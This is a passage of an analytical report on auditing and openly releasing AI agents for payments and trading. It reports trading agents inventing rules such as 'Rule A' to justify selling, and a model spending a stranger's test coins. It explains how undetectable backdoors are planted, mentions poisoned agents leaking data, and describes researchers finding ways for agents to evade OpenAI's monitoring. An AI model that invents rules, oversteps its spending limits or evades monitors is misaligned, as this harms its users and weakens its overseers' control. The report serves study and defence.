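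Other tools search the weights for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can produce clues about the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to a special "deployment" marker, it pointed to phrases about deployment, but none of them set the backdoor off.

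### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by such tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to people the bank would normally reject.

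"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from an auditor who can only send queries. In a model that screens loan applications, for example, the trainer adds a check for a digital signature. As with a cryptocurrency payment, only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify it. The model behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature. Without the key, an auditor cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof applies to any method of training a classifier and assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't produce an application that triggers the backdoor.

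Another proof shows that even an auditor with both the weights and the training data may be unable to detect a backdoor. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but secretly rigs the random numbers that set up the model. To tell the result from a clean model, an auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that experts believe are infeasible, including some that underlie newer forms of encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer, not for the large language models that run agents, and they left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

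A fully open release therefore can't rule out every backdoor. The auditor could prevent the use of rigged random numbers by supplying the numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them, but producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to the model's inputs, which can disrupt small secret changes. In a payment agent, however, the noise could change a digit in an account number and send the money to the wrong place.

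Backdoors that enter through poisoned training data are easier to analyse. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers cases where the rule for the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

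The auditor must already have examples that trigger the backdoor, perhaps from records of earlier thefts, so the proof is little help against a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered. The proof also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which only someone who controls the model can insert. Published weights therefore offer better protection against a stranger who poisons a dataset than against a dishonest publisher.

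### How did the developer make it?

To find out how a developer made a model, an auditor needs to know what the developer released, and the word "open" is a poor guide to that. *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (Liu Yanglet, Cao and Deng, 2024) uses "openwashing" to mean marketing weights as open while restricting their use through the licence. It recommends the Model Openness Framework, which ranks models by 16 components.

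The framework has three classes. An "open model" comes with its final weights and basic documentation. "Open tooling" adds the code for training and testing, and "open science" adds the training data and intermediate snapshots. A model with published weights but secret training data can't reach the third class. The framework ranks models, so a firm choosing a payment agent would have to ask separately about the harness and the tools.

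If a developer publishes all of a model's training data, outsiders can search it for the source of the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Ai2's Olmo models. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. It looks up passages in an index that sorts the training text alphabetically from every possible starting point, so it doesn't have to read the whole collection.

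For one Olmo model, the index covers 4.6 trillion text tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds on a machine with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. In one case, Olmo solved a contest problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. The tool found the same calculation, including the answer, 210, in data from the model's final training stage.

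Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. Matches may also be scarce in a model's decisions, which are what an auditor most wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to study an Olmo model's moral judgements, and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. For a payment agent, a search might find the source of a phrase about checking invoices but not explain why the agent paid a particular invoice.

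Code is even harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the tool ineffective on passages longer than 15 text tokens if someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. An agent that adapted a known attack on a smart contract could easily rename them.

Retraining gives better evidence of what caused a fault. An auditor can remove the suspected training records, train the agent again and see whether the fault disappears. Retraining on trillions of text tokens is impractical, but an agent's final fine-tuning can be small and cheap.

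The auditor would need several runs, because training involves chance. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one of their training runs four times with different random numbers, and their backdoor worked from 23% to 99.7% of the time.

### What did the agents do with real money?

In 2026 the company DX Research Group let agents trade its users' money and kept detailed records. Its study, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,505 agents that traded 12 memecoins on the Base blockchain over 21 days. Memecoins are tokens whose price depends mostly on attention. Users supplied more than 5,000 ETH, and each agent traded from its own vault, a smart contract that held one user's funds.

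All the agents used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The company ran the model itself and kept its version, settings and instruction template fixed throughout the event. Users set five sliders, including ones for trading activity and trade size, and could describe a strategy in their own words. They could pause an agent or withdraw uninvested ETH, but could not choose individual trades.

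Each agent had to buy, sell or do nothing roughly every five minutes. The harness rejected trades that broke its limits, and the vault did not let the agent withdraw money or change the user's settings. The agents made 7.5 million decisions, which led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain and about $20 million of trading. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, and the fees totaled roughly $460,000. The network completed 99.9% of the transactions that the harness submitted, not counting trades the harness had rejected.

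Most of the failures were discovered before launch, while the company was testing 24 revisions of the agents' instructions. Barton and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved situations to compare versions. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning.

| Failure | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents invented rules, such as "Rule A", to justify selling | Told them that past decisions were context, not precedent, and banned invented rules | Fell from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell |
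| Agents did nothing because they read about the 2.3% fee before the market news | Put the fee next to typical daily price moves of 10% to 50% | Fee-led decisions to do nothing fell from 32.5% to below 10% |
| Agents sold a token facing elimination, although its holders would receive compensation | Explained the payout before showing the price crash | ETH put to use rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Agents treated suggested levels of inaction as targets, so the highest activity setting produced less trading than the middle one | Replaced the numbers with comparisons | Trading rose with the slider again |
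| Agents traded according to the time since their last trade | Banned fixed schedules and filtered repetitive memories | Became less common in the sampled reasoning |

When the company moved the sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first, the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

The figures for ETH put to use and for trading rates are stronger evidence than the fall in invented rules because they measure actions. The fall in invented rules is based on what the agents wrote, so some agents may have stopped naming a rule without changing how they traded.

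During the event, the sliders largely worked as intended. Agents on the most active setting traded in 16.8% of their decisions, compared with 2.8% on the least active. The trade-size slider raised the typical purchase from about 2% of an agent's available ETH to about 95%.

But the agents often made the same trade at about the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Over the whole event, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. The agents didn't communicate, but they saw the same market data. The study cannot separate the effect of sharing a model and instructions from traders' ordinary tendency to follow one another.

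### What the study needed weights for

Almost none of these findings required inspecting the weights. Anyone can find the trades and the waves of buying and selling in the public transactions. The users' settings were also on the blockchain, so an outsider could check whether larger trade-size settings led to larger trades. The company found the invented rules and the fixation on fees in its logs of instructions and reasoning. To test its corrections, it had to rerun the model on saved situations, which it could also have done with a hosted model.

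Barton and colleagues report a similar experiment with a closed model, in which changes to the harness raised a Claude model's share of correctly prepared token swaps from about 96% to 99.9%. The only work they mention that needed access to a model's internals was separate research into how models represent market signals.

Open weights make it easier to investigate a decision later. Suppose an auditor has the full input that led to a disputed sale. The agents' choices involved some randomness, so the auditor could run the same model on that input 100 times. If it sells in 90 runs, the sale was typical behaviour, but if it sells in only two, the sale was more likely a chance result. An auditor can run this test on a closed model only while the developer still offers the same version.

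Employees of the company that ran the event wrote the study, which covers one market, one model and a small set of tokens. Outsiders can check the trades but not the failure rates, which come from internal records. A bank's customers and critics would see even less, because its payments are not public.

### Who gets to see the logs?

The logs of a downloaded agent belong to whoever runs it. DX Research Group could study its agents in detail, but publishing Qwen's weights did not let Alibaba see what those agents did.

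A closed provider has records of its customers' requests, but they are useful only if someone looks at them. OpenAI took three months to notice that its model had spent a stranger's test coins. The provider also decides which outsiders may see the records.

Casper and colleagues propose ways for closed developers to give auditors deeper access without publishing anything. Auditors could run any analysis on the developer's servers, including every white-box test the paper lists, but could not copy the weights. Developers could also let auditors work on their premises, as governments do for International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

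In October 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of this. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test AI models or study how they work. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

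Researchers with access inside a company can learn things that they could not learn from published weights and data. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. The two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring one major type of training. Nobody could have discovered this from a model's weights, because it concerned the company's procedures.

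The public still has to rely on the evaluators' word. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR saw some examples suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, but the public version of its review leaves them out, so readers can't examine them.

### When an audit needs public release

Privileged access is enough for most audits of a closed agent if the developer grants it in full and cannot block the findings. Evaluators can search the weights for backdoors, inspect the training data and repeat parts of the training without anyone else receiving a copy. If the agent can steal, publishing this material would give it to thieves as well as auditors. Evaluators can also examine customers' transactions under confidentiality rules, which is better than publishing them.

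Auditors need a public release when their work must not depend on the developer's permission. A customer who suspects a hosting company of switching models needs an independent copy to compare with the hosted one. A court may need to rerun an agent's decision years after the developer has withdrawn that version. Critics a company would never invite can also test a published model, and a small firm can test it on its own confidential invoices.

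To find out what happened to the money, the auditor needs the operator's logs and a record the operator cannot alter, such as a public blockchain for cryptocurrency or bank statements for ordinary payments. An agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute, as the silent leaks in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment show.

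## Does open release spread power over agents or move it to other hands?

People who can inspect an agent do not necessarily share in the money it makes or have a say in how others use it. Companies that publish models often promise these things too, and call it "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four different goals behind the word:

- Use: more people can run AI systems.
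- Development: more people can help to build and adapt them.
- Profit: more people share in the money that AI makes.
- Control: more people have a say in decisions about AI, including whether a developer should publish a model. Seger and colleagues call this governance.

Progress towards one goal can set back another. If most people want nobody to be able to download an agent that robs smart contracts, respecting their wish gives the public more control but lets fewer people use the agent. Seger and colleagues put public control first because they think the other three goals are worth pursuing only if the people affected want them.

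They also point out that people can benefit from a tool without having access to it. A few approved researchers could use a drug-discovery system that might also design poisons, and everyone could buy the resulting medicines. Likewise, a security team could keep an agent that finds flaws private and use it to scan every project's contracts for free.

### The cost of running a released model

Downloading Kimi K3 is free, but few people own a machine that can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common level of compression, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300, an AI chip for data centres, has 288 gigabytes, so five would hold the weights but leave almost no room for the text an agent is working on. An operator would probably use a standard server with eight. At an assumed rent of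 $5 per chip per hour, the server costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year.

Ai2's small command-line agent, Tmax 9B, needs only 4.5 gigabytes at the same compression, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. The laptop's owner can run it without anyone's permission but gets a far less capable agent.

People can also pay a hosting company for each request. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a platform where developers use open and closed models from many companies. The average price per million text tokens there fell from 88 cents in early January 2026 to 14 cents at the end of November. Agents use a lot of tokens because they resend their instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October an average agent request carried about 86,200 tokens, roughly 24 times as many as a request from a person.

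| How the agent runs | Memory the user must provide for the weights | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tmax 9B on a laptop | 4.5 gigabytes | 20 cents of electricity a day, if the laptop draws 50 watts |
| Kimi K3 on a rented eight-chip server | 1,400 gigabytes | $960 a day |
| A hosted model at OpenRouter's average price | None | 1.2 cents per average agent request |

At the average price for a hosted model, a firm would need to make about 80,000 requests a day before renting its own server became cheaper, even if one server could handle them all. Kimi K3 may cost more than average. At ten times the average price, the break-even point would be about 8,000 requests a day, enough to process 800 invoices at ten requests each. A large company might have that much work, but a corner shop would not.

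Open release makes agents cheaper even for people who never download anything. OpenRouter estimated that customers switching to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28% of the fall in its average price. Reusing stored input accounted for another 33%.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can close accounts, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But a customer who loses access can use the same model through another host or, with enough money, run it privately. The foreign firms that lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 did not have that option.

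Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between whether a person has an agent, how good it is, and how many copies they can run. Open weights help people get an agent, but computing power and engineering skill then become the main limits. In Peng and colleagues' tests of 30 combinations of harness and model on financial work, the strongest used the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored only 53.5 out of 100 on its weakest kind of task. Access to a leading model was therefore not enough to produce a dependable financial agent.

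Differences in how many agents each party runs may last longer. A household might run one agent while an investment fund runs thousands of copies of the same model. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that groups of agents can do better than single agents on complex tasks, but that the benefit can shrink a lot when the agents are very alike.

### Who publishes, adapts and hosts open models?

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads of 851,000 models there, including ones for images and speech. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads. In the year to August 2025, people with no listed organisation published the models behind 33.8% of downloads of models less than a year old, and online or international groups published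 those behind another 23.8%.

By this measure, development has spread widely, though many of these publishers adapt other people's models. The largest publisher in that year, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads and repackages models to run on ordinary computers.

Far fewer developers make the original models than adapt them. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads by March 2026, or 46% of the total, and 69% of the new adaptations published in February were built on Qwen. Thousands of developers can therefore make their own agents that all inherit one company's mistakes.

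China's share of open-model use depends on the measure used. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports Hugging Face's figure for downloads, while *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers choose for their papers.

| Measure | Chinese developers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models, to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New adaptations of those models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
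| Downloads of all kinds of open model under a year old, year to August 2025 | 17% | Longpre and colleagues |
| All downloads on Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41% | 龙 |
| Open-weight models in research papers that used one model family | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| Tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter, 2026 | 83%, from seven companies | 凤凰网 |

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automatic test may download a small model every night, while a company can download a large one once and serve a million customers with it. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Token counts measure work more closely, but Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's token data because the platform has a limited range of customers and models.

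Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic has grown, though the exact shares are less certain. *State of AI*, an earlier study of the platform, put Chinese open models at as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. In one week of November 2026, Chinese models handled at least 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* attributes 79% of the platform's tokens that month to accounts that behaved like agents, up from 19% a year earlier.

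Developers also disclose less than they used to about how they make open models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. A small firm can still adapt a model without that data, but it can't rebuild it.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone does little to spread power. Even a free model needs computing power to run and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies own much of both. Those companies can also profit from improvements that outsiders make without pay.

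The cost of running Kimi K3 supports their point about computing. The history of open models gives less support to the idea that early leaders stay in charge. France's Mistral led downloads after ChatGPT appeared, then Meta's Llama, then Qwen. Meta had 37.4% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none of its models were among the ten most used. Users left quickly when a better free model appeared. But the servers could have had the same owners throughout, and downloads and token counts don't show who those owners were.

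### Why do companies give models away?

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3. Three days after launching the model in July 2026, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let Moonshot benefit from servers that other companies had already paid for. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and access to its own service.

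Openness also serves a political purpose. At a conference in Shanghai that month, China's president Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in AI. Chan thinks American companies risk losing influence if developers around the world find Chinese models the easiest to adopt.

Responding to Kimi K3's release, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He acknowledged that K3 seemed very good.

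OpenRouter's figures offer some evidence against the concern that free models will leave nobody able to earn money from AI. Between January and November 2026, the average price fell by 84%, but total spending on the platform rose to 8.4 times its earlier level. The figures do not separate developers' income from what hosts kept, so they do not show whether publishing a model can pay for training the next one. Ball's employer has a stake in the answer, since it sells access to closed models.

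Defenders of openness are more worried about dependence on closed services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a technology company would not want to hand its core abilities to a service it cannot inspect or control, as 龙 reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned that if learning flows in only one direction, whoever owns the learning systems will collect its value. Both men have a commercial interest in the issue, but a firm whose agents pay its suppliers has good reason to share their concern, because a hosting company could learn from those payments and sell a better service to the firm's competitors.

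NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, also credited open weights with moving market control away from a few large developers. Later data only partly support this, because much of the control that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost went to Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### How much does dependence on Chinese developers matter?

A user of Qwen depends on Alibaba less than a user of ChatGPT depends on OpenAI. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, agents already running on Qwen would keep working, although their owners would eventually want a newer model from somewhere.

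They would have alternatives. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a benchmark for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times the benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that future open models might come from large American companies instead of Alibaba or Moonshot.

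Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. Landay warned that users may not know what is in an open-weight model or whether it will "phone home" with their data. Weights can't contact anyone by themselves, but an agent that runs on them can if it has internet access. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents leaked private information this way. A firm can reduce the danger by running the model on its own servers and letting the agent contact only approved addresses.

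This would not help if the backdoor misused an approved action, for example by paying a real supplier too much. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would not remove the danger either, since an auditor can't rule out a backdoor in either model. The buyer has to choose which developer to trust, and that choice depends on facts about companies and governments that download counts don't measure.

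### Who made money from open trading agents?

Publishing a model does not distribute the profits from it. Under a permissive licence, such as the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another company can host the model and keep everything its customers pay. Users gain from lower prices, but they own no part of the host or the developer. Seger and colleagues discuss more direct ways to spread profits, including taxes and a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits.

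Some cryptocurrency projects seemed to offer the public a share. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied projects that promised their agents would invest money on a blockchain. Many used ElizaOS, an open-source harness with more than 90 add-ons, some for trading. A project typically kept a treasury of coins to invest and sold the public its own token. The token's price depended on demand and was not reliably linked to the treasury's profits. The tokens of one agent, Axelrod, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

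Yu and colleagues compared 11 project treasuries on the Solana blockchain with the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total and the token holders were down $191.7 million. These figures include paper gains and losses on unsold coins. At the height of the boom, the holders had been ahead by more than $2.4 billion.

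About 62% of the wallets lost money and 28% made money. Among the winners, the top 1% (2,590 wallets) took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, both much larger than the net loss of $191.7 million.

The net loss also depends heavily on one project, Aiccelerate DAO. Its 9,982 holders, about 1% of the wallets, lost an average of $16,614 each. Their combined loss was about $166 million, equal to 87% of the net loss. The median holder of ai16z, the largest project's token, lost $3.93. Holders of two other tokens, Truth Terminal and Zerebro, were ahead as a group, although most of their wallets had lost money.

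Some winners may have earned more than these figures suggest. Yu and colleagues worked out trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they could not tell a purchase from a gift. If a founder received free tokens and later sold them, the method would treat the tokens as bought at the market price and understate the profit. A wallet is also not the same as a person, because one person can own several wallets and an exchange can hold many customers' coins in one.

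The study does not show that openness caused the losses, because it has no comparison group of closed platforms and the whole market was falling. Solana's coin fell 54% from peak to trough, though the agents' tokens fell 93% on average. The authors work for companies with an interest in the industry, including the investment firm Pantera Capital, and describe the market as immature rather than fundamentally flawed.

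It is also weak evidence of how well a good trading agent would do. In a separate sample of ten projects, only three actively traded with pooled funds, and Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software was making the trading decisions. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

The study does show that free tools can let many people build agents without spreading the profits. More than 17,000 agents had launched on another platform, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025. An agent that did trade well might also be hard to share. If its strategy is public, other traders can buy just before it does and take part of its profit, but if it is secret, insiders can use what they know at the other investors' expense. Yu and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that shared investment programs face this trade-off.

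### Does a weaker agent cost its owner money?

Anthropic tested this with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings without asking them to approve the deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods in only one. In two of the others, each employee's agent had an even chance of being Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

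For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

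Both Claude models are closed, so the experiment measures the effect of a better model, not of openness. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included open models in simulated negotiations over electronics, cars and houses. The strong agent ran on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. The weak ones used OpenAI's older, closed GPT-3.5 or one of two small open-weight Qwen models.

Compared with deals between two copies of R1, a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more as the buyer and received 7% to 14% less as the seller. The smaller Qwen model also went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for R1. R1, the more capable model, got the better deals, and it is an open model.

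A person who can run only a small model at home may therefore do worse against a company with a large one. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a similar weakness in simulated shopping. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, did nearly as well as the leading closed models when the market showed them only the best matches, but fell behind when they had to search for themselves. Another open model, Qwen3-14b, did badly in both cases, and sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

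However, capability does not decide the outcome of every negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) simulated 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models wasted less of a deal's value and avoided bad mistakes. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

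But the company that made the model was a better predictor of whether the buyer or the seller got the larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model was also the weakest seller against other companies' models, getting 27% of the gains.

Instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt stated how costly delay was, and Liang and Xu found that these settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the gains. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. This may be because Liang and Xu gave their agents a number to calculate with, while Anthropic's volunteers mostly asked for a bargaining style.

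Money may not be the main obstacle to getting a good agent. On a $20,000 car, the 2% penalty that Zhu and colleagues measured would be $400. A hundred agent requests would cost about $1.20 at OpenRouter's average price, or $12 with a model ten times as expensive. Open release helps by keeping these prices low, but a buyer who doesn't realise that their agent bargains badly still has no reason to replace it.

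### Could a few owners of agents dominate everyone else?

A published payment agent gives its user more control, because the user can set the spending rules, refuse an update and stop the agent from favouring its maker's business partners. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents could also greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. For example, a shopper's agent could compare prices across the web instead of relying on one marketplace's rankings. But the marketplace could block the agent, and a bank could refuse its payments. Sharp and colleagues expect companies that control such services to have considerable influence over what agents can do, whoever owns the model.

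People who fear concentration argue that better agents win more deals and trades. Their owners can spend the proceeds on more agents and use the data from each deal to improve them. Smaller rivals fall further behind, until a few companies can decide who may trade and on what terms. Those companies, or governments with power over them, could also use thousands of agents to swamp a public consultation or send each voter tailored propaganda. Wide release would give rivals and citizens' groups agents before this happened.

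The bargaining experiments support the first step, although most of the advantages they measured would not alone let anyone dominate a market. Exclusive access can matter more in theft. In Gervais and Zhou's model, a thief without rivals can profit from contracts half as valuable as those a thief with rivals would need. Sharp and colleagues explain how early advantages could build on each other but do not measure this effect. The rapid turnover among open models is weak evidence on this point, because switching is unusually easy when the models are free. The argument about political danger rests on what agents could do, not on a measured effect on any vote or law.

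Open release does most to counter the claim that rivals can't catch up, because it gives them a capable model, usually some months after the best closed ones. But it doesn't give them equal numbers of agents. Anyone with $960,000 a day could rent a thousand of the eight-chip servers and run the same free weights on all of them.

### Could wide release arm people whom nobody can restrain?

The opposite fear is that a few malicious people could do great damage with an agent that nobody can recall. Even if nearly everyone used a released agent responsibly, one user could steal from thousands of people. On this view, a handful of powerful companies is safer than a million private owners, because courts and governments can at least give orders to a company.

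The evidence for this fear is mixed so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over small simulated networks, but no known criminal case is a confirmed theft using an open-weight model. The most downloaded models are also small and have limited abilities.

The size of the most capable models places some restraint on how people use them. NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. Someone who rents a server for Kimi K3 also leaves payment records, unless the account is stolen. This restraint will weaken if developers fit the same abilities into models that run on a laptop.

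Both fears depend on how much power a capable agent gives its owner. If it gives very little, companies gain little by keeping such agents to themselves, and publishing them does little harm. If it gives a great deal, both dangers are serious. It would be inconsistent to argue that an agent is too weak to be dangerous when published but strong enough to let its maker dominate the economy.

A mistaken decision to keep an agent closed is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A government can break up a company or force it to share access, but it can't reverse a release. However, a company that had already gained enough power might be able to block such measures, so delaying release has risks too.

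Open release does not settle who should decide whether a model is released. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it alone made that decision for everyone the model might help or harm, and Anthropic did the same when it withheld Mythos Preview. Seger and colleagues suggest giving such decisions to a representative group of citizens, chosen by lottery and advised by experts. They note that Meta has tried similar methods for other difficult questions.

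A public decision to restrict a model would also have to work in practice. In 2023 Meta gave only approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone leaked them within about a week. After a 2024 consultation that received 332 comments, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet show whether restrictions on open weights were justified. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

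## What can a publisher do to limit harm and still publish?

A developer who decides to publish an agent can still limit the harm before training, before release, at release and afterwards. Early decisions matter most because they shape every copy people download. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in refusals, so publishers need safeguards that don't depend on refusals.

### Removing dangerous training data

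One approach is to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with weapons-related biology filtered out. Developers could use the same method to filter out text about attacks on banks or smart contracts.

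A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and accepted any with fewer than two. That cleared about 92% of the main collection with very little computation. A small language model then judged the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection.

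The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer options to compare. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million text tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtering largely held up, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $170 at an assumed $5 per chip per hour, so a determined attacker could afford to train them for much longer.

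O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material would be harder than paying for the computing. Their own attack used about 24,000 specialist documents from a project that cost more than $200,000. Thieves who target smart contracts would find material more easily, because past thefts are recorded on public blockchains and catalogues such as DeFiHackLabs include working replays of them.

Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about the subject when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, and an agent with internet access can often find one itself. Park and Gleason's agent similarly looked up a real thief's transactions.

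O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge than on general tendencies, since removing toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse. Attacking a smart contract requires some specialist knowledge, but also ordinary programming skill that honest users want. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when defenders need the same skills.

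Filtering may therefore also hurt honest users. A filter based on words associated with contract thefts would also remove many security audits, and a model trained without those audits might be worse at protecting contracts. But a firm that adapts a filtered model is less likely to make it dangerous by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after training.

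The filter creates an extra problem for publishers of fully open models, because it gathers the dangerous documents in one place. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed.

### Did Moonshot's filter work?

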